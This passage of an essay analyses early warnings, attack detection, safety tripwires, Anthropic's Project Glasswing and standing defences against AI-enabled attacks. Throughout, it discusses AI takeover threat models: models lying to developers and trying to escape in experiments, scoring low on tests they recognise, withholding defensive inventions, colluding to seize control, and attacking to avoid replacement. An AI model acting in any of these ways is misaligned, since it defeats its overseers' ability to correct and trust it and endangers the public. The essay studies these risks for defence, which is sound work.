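A warning shot helps only if it changes what people do, and many do not. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that governments make major changes when three things come together: a problem that has their attention, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics. A disaster draws attention to the problem and may make the politics more favourable, but somebody usually has to have prepared the proposal beforehand.

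For example, Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the American drug industry, and his reform bill was in trouble when news broke in 1962 that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely abroad, had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed a version of the bill within months. It required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. The disaster got the law passed, but much of the law's content came from Kefauver's earlier proposal.

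A warning about AI can lead to suitable policy only if people notice it, recognise that AI caused it and connect it with the larger danger, and if it comes early enough and a proposal is ready. If a warning has an independent 70% chance of meeting each of these five conditions, it has only a 17% chance of meeting them all. Ten such warnings would give an 84% chance that at least one succeeds, which is a reason for optimism if small failures are common.

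But people can also get used to repeated warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is already happening. They recall that around 2010, people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in experiments, and there was little reaction. Each new case is slightly worse than one people have already accepted.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson. A disaster clear enough to frighten everyone would probably involve a fairly weak AI, since a superintelligent one would not leave survivors a chance to react. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the danger lay in bad people and that the world needed better AI to defend against them. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a global ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous,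 even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. Governments can also react strongly against the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

Such examples show that people can fail to learn from a shock, but they leave out the many cases in which people did learn. The response to the incidents of 2026 was mixed. Within about a month of its first disclosure, Anthropic had paused some security tests, installed a monitor that blocks escape attempts and asked outside testers to check that their test environments were sealed. It also called for governments and companies to agree on a verifiable way of pacing AI development, which no single company could arrange. The fixes that came quickly were ones a single organisation could make alone,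 and they addressed the particular failure that had just happened.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a position that depends heavily on warnings. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action on AI will eventually be justified, but he first wants stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, with enough detail to write rules that could address it. For now he favours limited rules while people find out whether such evidence exists. This approach avoids burdensome rules against dangers that may never appear, and it suits accidents and misuse, where small cases should greatly outnumber large ones. It works much less well for an AI system that is waiting for a better chance to act, because such a system would give little concrete evidence of danger until it acted.

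## Detecting preparations instead of harm

An attacker who avoids small attempts still has to prepare for a large one. The AIs in *AI 2027* spend about thirty months preparing, and the capabilities on the RAND team's list would also take time to acquire. Someone could notice these preparations before anyone is harmed.

### The race with an earlier start

Let L be the time from the first preparation that an observer could see until the attacker is able to strike. Defenders win if

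D + R < L

D now ends when someone able to act recognises that an attack is being prepared, and R ends when the attacker can no longer complete the preparations. In the earlier example, an attacker prepares for three years and strikes for three hours. If the last two years of preparation leave visible traces, and an agency needs eighteen months to understand them and three more to intervene, it stops the attacker three months before the planned strike.

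L ends when the attacker becomes able to strike, even if the attack is planned for later, because an attacker who discovers an investigation may strike early. An early strike might be a fairly good outcome if the attacker can reach only ten of fifty targets, but a terrible one if the attacker was almost ready. Investigators therefore have to work secretly as well as quickly.

Preparations also have no victims. The police know after a bombing that there has been a crime, but an agency watching purchases has to guess what the buyer intends, and nearly everyone who buys the same goods has an honest use for them.

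### What there is to see

| Sign | What a monitor might find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A model that passes a hard test of hacking or biology | Models nobody tests, and models that behave differently when tested |
| Access | Many small requests to a model that add up to an attack | Downloaded models running on the attacker's own machines |
| Purchases | Orders for DNA, laboratory equipment or large numbers of chips | Orders split among suppliers, and attacks that need only software |
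| Communications | Recruitment, instructions, messages between AI agents | Encrypted messages, and attackers who need no accomplices |

The earliest signs tend to be the vaguest. A test may show months ahead that a model could help someone make a weapon, but it can't show who will try. An intercepted message that names the target may come only a day before the attack.

Developers have started to look for attacks spread across many requests that each look harmless. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this purpose. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends research on monitoring groups of AI agents for coordinated misuse and on screening DNA orders worldwide. It also points out that people can use openly downloadable models without any oversight. The second row of the table therefore doesn't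 apply to anyone content with a slightly older model.

A secret loyalty in a government's AI system would show up in almost none of these places. The government would buy the system through an ordinary contract, the builder would be authorized to access it, and the plot might need only one person.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

For decades, scholars of war have studied how to recognise preparations for an attack. In the classic work on the problem, *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked how Japan could surprise the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941 even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. She called the evidence that pointed to the real attack *signals*, and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence *noise*. Different agencies held different pieces of the evidence, and nobody put them together.

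The United States had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, but it also had intelligence pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts. Earlier warnings had come to nothing, which lowered the Americans' guard, and planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

The signals that preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor are easy to pick out now because we know where the attack happened. An analyst reading the same files in November 1941 didn't know that, and more files might have made her job harder. Similarly, collecting more data about AI users will help only if it adds signals faster than it adds noise.

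In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling blames strategic surprise partly on people's inability to "rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. The blog compares this with United Flight 93, one of the four planes hijacked on 11 September 2001. Its passengers fought back because the fate of the earlier flights had shown them that this was not an ordinary hijacking. If all four planes had struck in the same minute, the passengers would have had no earlier attacks to learn from.

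### Warnings that leaders did not believe

In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1982) argues that intelligence services usually do warn political leaders of surprise attacks, and that the attacks succeed because the leaders do not believe the warnings. Stalin had abundant evidence in 1941 that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union, but he thought he could avert the attack by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke Hitler. Betts finds similar missed opportunities before Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts.

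In terms of the race, D ended only when Stalin believed the Soviet spies' reports, because the spies could not order the army to get ready themselves. Better sensors would not have shortened D much. Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that governments cannot prevent such failures by reorganising, since the evidence is ambiguous and reforms wear off.

Wohlstetter's and Betts's explanations overlap. Wohlstetter later wrote that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision", and a leader who has to choose among four possible targets has a good excuse for disbelief. But the explanations suggest different remedies: governments should invest in analysis if the main problem is noise, or decide beforehand what evidence will make them act if it is disbelief.

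Warnings sometimes work. In 1942, Navy codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort broke a key Japanese naval code and concluded that Japan planned to attack Midway Island. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* credits them with an important part in the victory that followed, in which American planes sank four Japanese aircraft carriers. But by then the two countries had been at war for six months, so nobody needed convincing that Japan might attack.

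Studies of surprise also leave out attacks that warnings prevented. If a country mobilises in time, its enemy may call off the attack, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. The historical record therefore makes warnings look less useful than they are, though nobody can say by how much.

### Fewer than one real alarm in a hundred

Ignoring an alarm looks foolish after an attack, but it is often the right decision. Suppose an agency monitors laboratories week by week, and real preparations for an attack occur in 1 of every 10,000 of these periods. Its detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of the innocent periods. The chance that a given alarm is real is

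0.95 × 0.0001 / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.94%

A million periods contain 100 real preparations, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 106 is real.

The detector is still very useful, because an attack is almost a hundred times more likely after an alarm than before it. An alarm justifies phoning the laboratory or looking more closely at its orders. But a government that arrested people or cut off a data centre at every alarm would nearly always be responding to a false one, and if it bombed a foreign laboratory it might start a war.

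Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help. If it caught all 100 preparations, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 8.7%.

A second signal helps much more, provided it is independent of the first. The table shows what happens when the agency waits for several signals of the same quality before it acts.

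| Signals required | Real preparations caught, of 100 | False alarms per million periods | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Two | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

If the agency waited for three signals, it could defend a drastic response, but it would miss 14 real preparations instead of five. Waiting could also make it act too late. In the earlier example the agency had three months to spare, which wouldn't be enough if the second signal took four months to arrive. One compromise is to respond in steps, with an inspection after the first signal and stronger measures after the next.

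It is difficult to make detectors independent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, treats the decision to warn as updating probabilities on signals that may be independent or correlated. Suppose the second detector also goes off in half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both react to any large order from a new vaccine company. When both went off, they would then be right only 1.8% of the time. An attacker could exploit this by arranging harmless events that set off both detectors until the agency stopped paying attention.

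The answer also depends on how common real preparations are. If they occurred in 1 of 100 periods, a single alarm would be right 49% of the time. The Americans' position changed in roughly this way between Pearl Harbor and Midway. Nobody knows how common preparations for AI-enabled attacks are, and they may become more common as more people get access to capable models.

### Tripwires in safety frameworks

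A capability tripwire deals with Betts's problem by settling the decision in advance. AI developers set out their tripwires in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The core of such a framework is an "if-then" commitment. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, chooses tests for it, and promises particular safeguards if a model reaches the threshold.

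In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Adding safeguards without proof of danger produces false alarms, but an unnecessary filter on a chatbot does far less harm than a mistaken arrest, so a developer can tolerate many of them.

One way to set the threshold is an *uplift study*, in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it. The difference between the groups shows how much the model adds to what a would-be attacker could do anyway. The Singapore Consensus recommends pairing such studies with practical limits on acceptable risk.

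Most of these commitments are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law. A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and will be most tempted to do so when a valuable new model has just crossed it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a model that recognises the tests could score below a threshold it would otherwise cross.

The United States government now has its own tripwire. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, requires agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Because the tests are secret, it is harder for developers to prepare models for them, but outsiders can't check whether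 the threshold is sensible. Since the tests concern hacking, they would not catch a model that was dangerous only in biology.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The clearest case of defenders acting on a capability before its general release began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic also said that it did not plan to release the model to the public.

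In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws that the software's developers did not know about. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had fixed all three problems by the time of the announcement.

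Anthropic gave early access to eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

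The partners found flaws quickly. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about 50 partners' software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Progress there slowed at every step after discovery.

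| Step, by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model found a flaw it rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Experts checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported a serious flaw to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

The reported flaws include some sent unchecked at the maintainers' request. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some overworked maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Part of the shortfall was due to timing, since developers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. Businesses repairing their own code moved much faster. They used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks and didn't have to coordinate with volunteers.

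The backlog remained after five months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings of all severities. Fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer, and Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 as fixed, though its dashboard listed 421. Claude and the maintainers had both rated some of the findings, and Claude considered 91.5% of these serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. In May, Anthropic had projected that the model's open-source findings would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even at the rate implied by the dashboard's total, about 84 fixes a month, fixing that many would take almost four years.

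Project Glasswing avoided the failure Betts describes because the people who detected the danger believed it and acted within weeks. They cut the time needed to find a flaw, but R also includes the time needed to check, report and repair it, and then to persuade millions of users to install the update.

### How long the head start lasted

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company had moved on from its view that all existing safeguards were inadequate. Separate AI systems detect requests to Fable 5 about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way around this protection, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

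If those safeguards hold, the defenders' head start lasts until attackers get a comparable model that lacks such safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at "at most a few months". The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind. Counting from the April announcement, defenders could expect to lose their advantage between July 2026 and the spring of 2027.

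The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that defenders had much of an advantage to begin with. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) calls the project a public relations success and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks, which is good evidence that it was ahead in at least one respect. But if other models could already find many of the same flaws, attackers could have used those models instead of waiting for Mythos.

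By October, other models were finding important flaws. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how people using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The flaw let an attacker take over the computer running the site. The plan was to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw, but news of it leaked more than six hours early.

Defenders in general were also getting less time to fix published flaws. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'*, reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers took a median of 80 days to exploit a published flaw in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days the year before. An organisation that takes 90 days to install updates would have finished before the median exploit in 2025 but after it in 2026. Installing updates faster is also risky, because it leaves less time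 to test them. Microsoft traced an outage of almost 24 hours in November to a bug in a July update.

The number of published flaws passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for all of 2025, but the number that needed urgent repair had not grown much. Attackers were still making some progress. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the country's first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. Attackers can use agents without a Mythos-class model, so these cases don't mean the head start has ended.

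Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. If restricting a model gives defenders only a few months, they argue, the priority should be to strengthen these defenses in that time. The slow pace of repairs supports their argument, but it also shows that a few months can achieve little unless the work has already started.

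### Thirty days for the government

The executive order of 2 June also set up a voluntary way for developers to give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

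Thirty days is about twice the average time it took to fix one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and a third of the time finders usually wait before making a flaw public. That is enough time to test a model and fix the few most dangerous flaws it finds, but far too little to clear a backlog of thousands. The order also addresses the backlog more directly, by telling agencies to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to check flaws and decide which to fix first.

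Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions on releasing models, consider pre-release testing a fairly mild measure that could give defenders useful time. In practice, the government went further than the order suggests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market temporarily. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, although the order explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement.

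The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner gives an example of how officials could abuse such secrecy: a president could quietly name his own party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the opposition.

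Giving defenders early access also gives them exclusive access, which Davidson and colleagues list among the routes to an AI-enabled coup. If the same people get every new model first, they will always have a better one than everyone else, even if each lead lasts only thirty days. Conner wants Congress to set public rules for restricting models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

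## Defences that work without detection

Detectors, tripwires and early access all depend on somebody noticing a danger and acting on it in time. A *standing defence* is always on and works whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. It limits the damage that an unnoticed attack can do, so it can help even when T is zero, though it doesn't shorten D or R.

### Forces that survive a first strike

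Nuclear strategists faced this problem in the 1950s. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a bomber deters nobody if the enemy can destroy it on the ground. Deterrence depends on the ability to "strike second", that is, to hit back after absorbing an attack. This contradicted the view of many commentators that the United States and the Soviet Union could no longer fight an all-out war because each had bombs that could devastate the other. A response in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also called *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, agreed with Wohlstetter that a country should count the forces it would have left after an attack rather than the forces it has.

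Wohlstetter expected the Soviet Union to become able to attack with almost no warning, which made forces that could survive without warning much more useful than those that depended on it. Bombers on alert could take off in time if radar picked up slow Soviet bombers far away, but they would probably not escape missiles fired from submarines near the coast. American submarines hidden at sea and missiles in widely spaced shelters had a good chance of surviving even if nobody saw the attack coming.

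If a country spreads its forces over 1,000 sites and an attack destroys each site with 90% probability, about 100 sites survive. A second strike of the same size leaves about 10, and a third leaves about one. If the attacker can't see which sites it has already destroyed, each strike takes as many weapons as the one before but destroys only about a tenth as many sites.

A small force does not have this protection. The journalist Richard Rovere claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of those bombers surviving around one in a million, even if each had its own base and a very strong shelter. Odds that low could result from the enemy sending 1,000 missiles to each base, each with only a 1.4% chance of destroying the bomber there. The bomber's chance of surviving would then be 0.986¹⁰⁰⁰,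 or roughly one in a million.

Adding bases is also expensive. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy an unprotected squadron might cost sixteen million. After allowing for missiles that miss or fail, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one. Defenders therefore had to combine dispersal with shelters, concealment and movement.

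Survival was only one of six hurdles on his list. A force must also operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets. If 100 weapons survive and each has a 70% chance of clearing each of the last four hurdles, about 24 destroy their targets. Submarines were good at surviving but might never receive the order, because an attacker could jam their communications or destroy the command centres.

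### The server that was switched off

In 2017, the shipping company Maersk's computer network survived an attack by sheer luck. The malicious software, NotPetya, hit about 7,000 companies that did business with Ukraine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* (2025) recounts how Adam Banks, then Maersk's head of information security, ordered the network shut down after staff reported odd behaviour, which took six to eight hours. Maersk disconnected its Copenhagen office first, but only eight of that office's 3,492 computers still worked.

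Maersk's most serious loss was Active Directory, the system a Windows network uses to identify users and control what they may do. Maersk had copies on servers around the world (about 150, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*), and NotPetya corrupted all but one. The surviving copy was on a server in Lagos, Nigeria, that a 48-hour power cut had switched off before the attack. (The Cipher Brief puts the server in Ghana, but Maersk's own security chiefs say Lagos.) A local administrator removed the server's hard drive, and the company jet collected him and the drive.

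Andy Powell, a later security chief, says in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* that Maersk could recover only because of this copy, while Banks says it saved up to four weeks. Recovery was still slow. Powell says the systems were running again in nine days, but Banks says bringing the whole business back online took three months. He puts the cost at $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

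The 150 servers were far apart, like Wohlstetter's sites, but they shared a network, so distance did not protect them. If each server had been off for nine hours a year at random times, the chance of at least one being off at any given moment would have been about 14%. A company can avoid relying on chance by deliberately keeping one copy disconnected. Powell concluded that companies must keep backups offline and make sure that they work.

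An offline copy has weaknesses too. It grows out of date, and it is exposed to attack whenever someone connects it for an update. Alternating between two drives keeps one disconnected at all times, but malicious software that stayed hidden for months could get onto both. A surviving copy may also be hard to use. Maersk had other backups that NotPetya had not infected, but the index to them was on an infected server.

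### An eighteenfold cut in transmission

In *AI 2027*, a bioweapon silently infects almost everyone before the AI triggers it. Vitalik Buterin objects that the story gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He argues that if medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, as the scenario allows, people should also have far better standing defences against infection.

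He multiplies three improvements. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps cut airborne transmission by a factor of 4. Devices that immediately tell infected people to quarantine cut it by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences in the airways by 1.5. The total is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A disease's *reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks once defences bring new infections per case below 1. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, with an R₀ of about 15. If these measures cut transmission by a factor of 18, each measles case would cause about 0.83 new infections, so Buterin says they could stop even measles from spreading.

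The factor of 3, however, depends on a sensor detecting the infection within hours and the infected person then staying away from others. A pathogen designed to evade the sensor would remove this protection, leaving only the standing defences, which cut transmission by a factor of 6. That would be enough to stop the original strain of COVID-19 from spreading, with its R₀ of about 3, but each case of a disease with an R₀ of 15 would still infect 2.5 people on average.

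Even if detection fails, standing defences would slow an outbreak considerably. With no defences, a disease that infects 15 people per case grows from one case to a million in about five rounds of infection. If standing defences cut that to 2.5 people per case, it takes about fifteen rounds. If each round lasts ten days, responders gain about 100 days to notice the outbreak by some other means.

Far more people would also escape infection. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share of people who are never infected, s, satisfies

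s = e^(−R(1 − s))

where R is the number of infections per case at the start. At R = 15, about 2,400 of the world's eight billion people escape. At R = 2.5, about 860 million do. The model assumes that everyone mixes evenly and that nobody changes their behaviour, so the first figure is far too low for a world with remote islands. But the attack in *AI 2027* needs to reach nearly everyone before people realise what is happening, and standing defences that fail to stop the disease could still prevent that.

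The factors also assume that almost everyone adopts the measures. If clean air covers only the places where 70% of transmission occurs, it cuts total transmission by a factor of 2.1 instead of 4. The three measures together then cut transmission by a factor of about 9.5, too little to stop a disease with an R₀ of 15. Buterin grants that his countermeasures may look unrealistic on a short timeline, but he argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters in buildings.

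He is similarly optimistic about computer security, though he admits that few experts share his view. If good tools for finding flaws are widely available, developers can remove flaws before they release a program, so nobody has to detect attacks that exploit them. He expects flaws to remain where people can't state precisely what they want a program to do, and in software whose failure matters little. But he thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive.

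His biological defences can work against an AI that also has other weapons only if three conditions hold. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must not be able to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

### When a likely partial failure deters

Buterin argues only that an AI already in a powerful position might never attempt a biological attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part. He doesn't claim that people would win a biological war against such an AI.

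Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to an AI, a failed attack is worth 0, and carrying on without attacking is worth v. The AI attacks only if its chance of success, p, is greater than v. If it already gets 80% of what it wants, v is 0.8, so it needs a chance of more than 80%. Defences that reduce its chance from 95% to 70% would therefore prevent the attack, even though the attack would probably still have succeeded.

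But v may be much lower. Wohlstetter wrote that "deterrence is a matter of comparative risks", and warned that Soviet leaders might prefer a surprise attack if they otherwise faced a disastrous defeat elsewhere or a revolt that could spread to Russia. If developers are about to replace an AI, its v might be only 5%, far below its 70% chance of success. Replacing models frequently could therefore expose hidden intentions early, but it also weakens deterrence.

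A failed attack must also have consequences for the attacker. Air filters, unlike surviving bombers, give the defender no way to retaliate. If each attack has a 30% chance of success and the attacker can try again after every failure, five attempts give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Standing defences can buy time and save lives without any threat of retaliation, but they deter attacks far better if someone can still disarm the attacker after its first attempt.

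### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), a co-author of the scenario, posted Buterin's essay on LessWrong with a point-by-point reply. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than the attack in the story, and that careful preparation could foil any particular weapon. But he argued that a country could survive the first attack and still lose the war. France, for example, might protect its power grid and networks from a superintelligent hacker, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the American and Chinese economies.

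The researcher Abram Demski raised a second objection in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. All the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, so if a vaccine or a sensor could stop their takeover, they could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. Demski doubted that having hundreds of AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Kokotajlo expected few independent companies to be left anyway, because he thought the leading ones would have bought, merged with or crushed their rivals by 2028.

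Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, replied that the company could detect an AI withholding inventions. It could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make their own list separately. If the experts listed a good idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to withhold ideas. For instance, if the AI withheld five good ideas and the experts had a 20% chance of thinking of each, they would think of at least one about 67% of the time.

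Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such a gap meant. He drew a comparison with OpenAI, which could spend much more today on reforms that prevent a concentration of power. Few people take its failure to do so as proof of bad intent, because they disagree about which reforms it should make. An honest AI would miss some good ideas too. Davidson acknowledged that the company would probably not make the effort. Lukas Finnveden, another co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, thought the test could have a substantial effect if the whole company supported it, and Kokotajlo accepted that this would differ from his scenario.

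Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs only six months behind would lose, since the stronger side could find a strategy they had not thought of. He expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replied that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month lag would be tolerable. He took this as a reason to oppose merging all advanced AI development into one project. His answer is strongest for attacks that require factories and robots, since a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for construction.

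Even AIs from different companies might work together against people. Finnveden thought several misaligned AIs would probably cooperate to seize control and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would not make deals with people instead, since any one of them could report the others in exchange for a reward. People could also use courts and contracts to make their promises more credible, while AIs planning to break the law could not rely on either. Finnveden supported offering such deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected people to offer too little and to be unable to tell which AI was being truthful.

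Most of these replies concern defences that an advanced AI would design in 2028 or later. They don't apply to an air filter or offline hard drive that people have made, tested and installed beforehand, because its performance doesn't depend on any AI's loyalty. The replies are a good argument for building such defences early. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't read Buterin's essay when he commented, doubted that people build defences in advance. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by other AIs. His objection also applies to air filters, which can't protect anyone from a sudden attack unless they are already installed.

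### Two backups with one weakness

Buterin's multiplication assumes that each defence keeps working when another fails, and so does the usual case for keeping spares. If two backups each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together 0.01% of the time. Engineers use a simple model to allow for a shared cause. Let q be the chance that one backup fails, and β the fraction of its failures whose cause also disables the other. Then

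chance that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, a joint failure is about eleven times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent. The table shows what happens if more backups have the same weakness.

| Backups | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
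|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

The third backup hardly helps because it doesn't address the shared cause. Halving β from 10% to 5% would help much more, cutting the chance that two backups fail together to 0.059%. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protections that rely on different technologies, signals or power sources.

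The same problem affects the 1,000 dispersed sites. If they fail independently, about 100 survive and the chance of losing every one is negligible. But if they all depend on one communications system, which the attacker has a 90% chance of disabling, they all remain usable or all fail together. The average number of usable sites is still 100, but the chance of losing every one is now 90%.

### An update with one field too many

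On 19 July 2024, a standing defence crashed the computers it was meant to protect. The security company CrowdStrike had sent an update to Falcon, its software that runs constantly on customers' computers to block attacks. Falcon expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Falcon then tried to read memory outside the permitted area, which caused the crash.

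Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them ran critical services. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the failure halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies. An airline with hundreds of spare computers could still have lost them all if each ran the same program and received the same file.

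Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they don't use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. NotPetya likewise did not affect Maersk's Linux systems and mainframes. In both cases, a second operating system protected an organisation better than a second copy of the same one. Running two operating systems also costs more, because staff need to learn and maintain both.

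Sending an update to a few machines first is a cheaper protection. If CrowdStrike had started with one in every thousand of the computers that crashed, about 8,500 would have failed, and the company could have stopped the rollout there. But this relies on detection and takes time. If the update is meant to block a new attack, most customers remain exposed while they wait for it.

### Models that make the same mistakes

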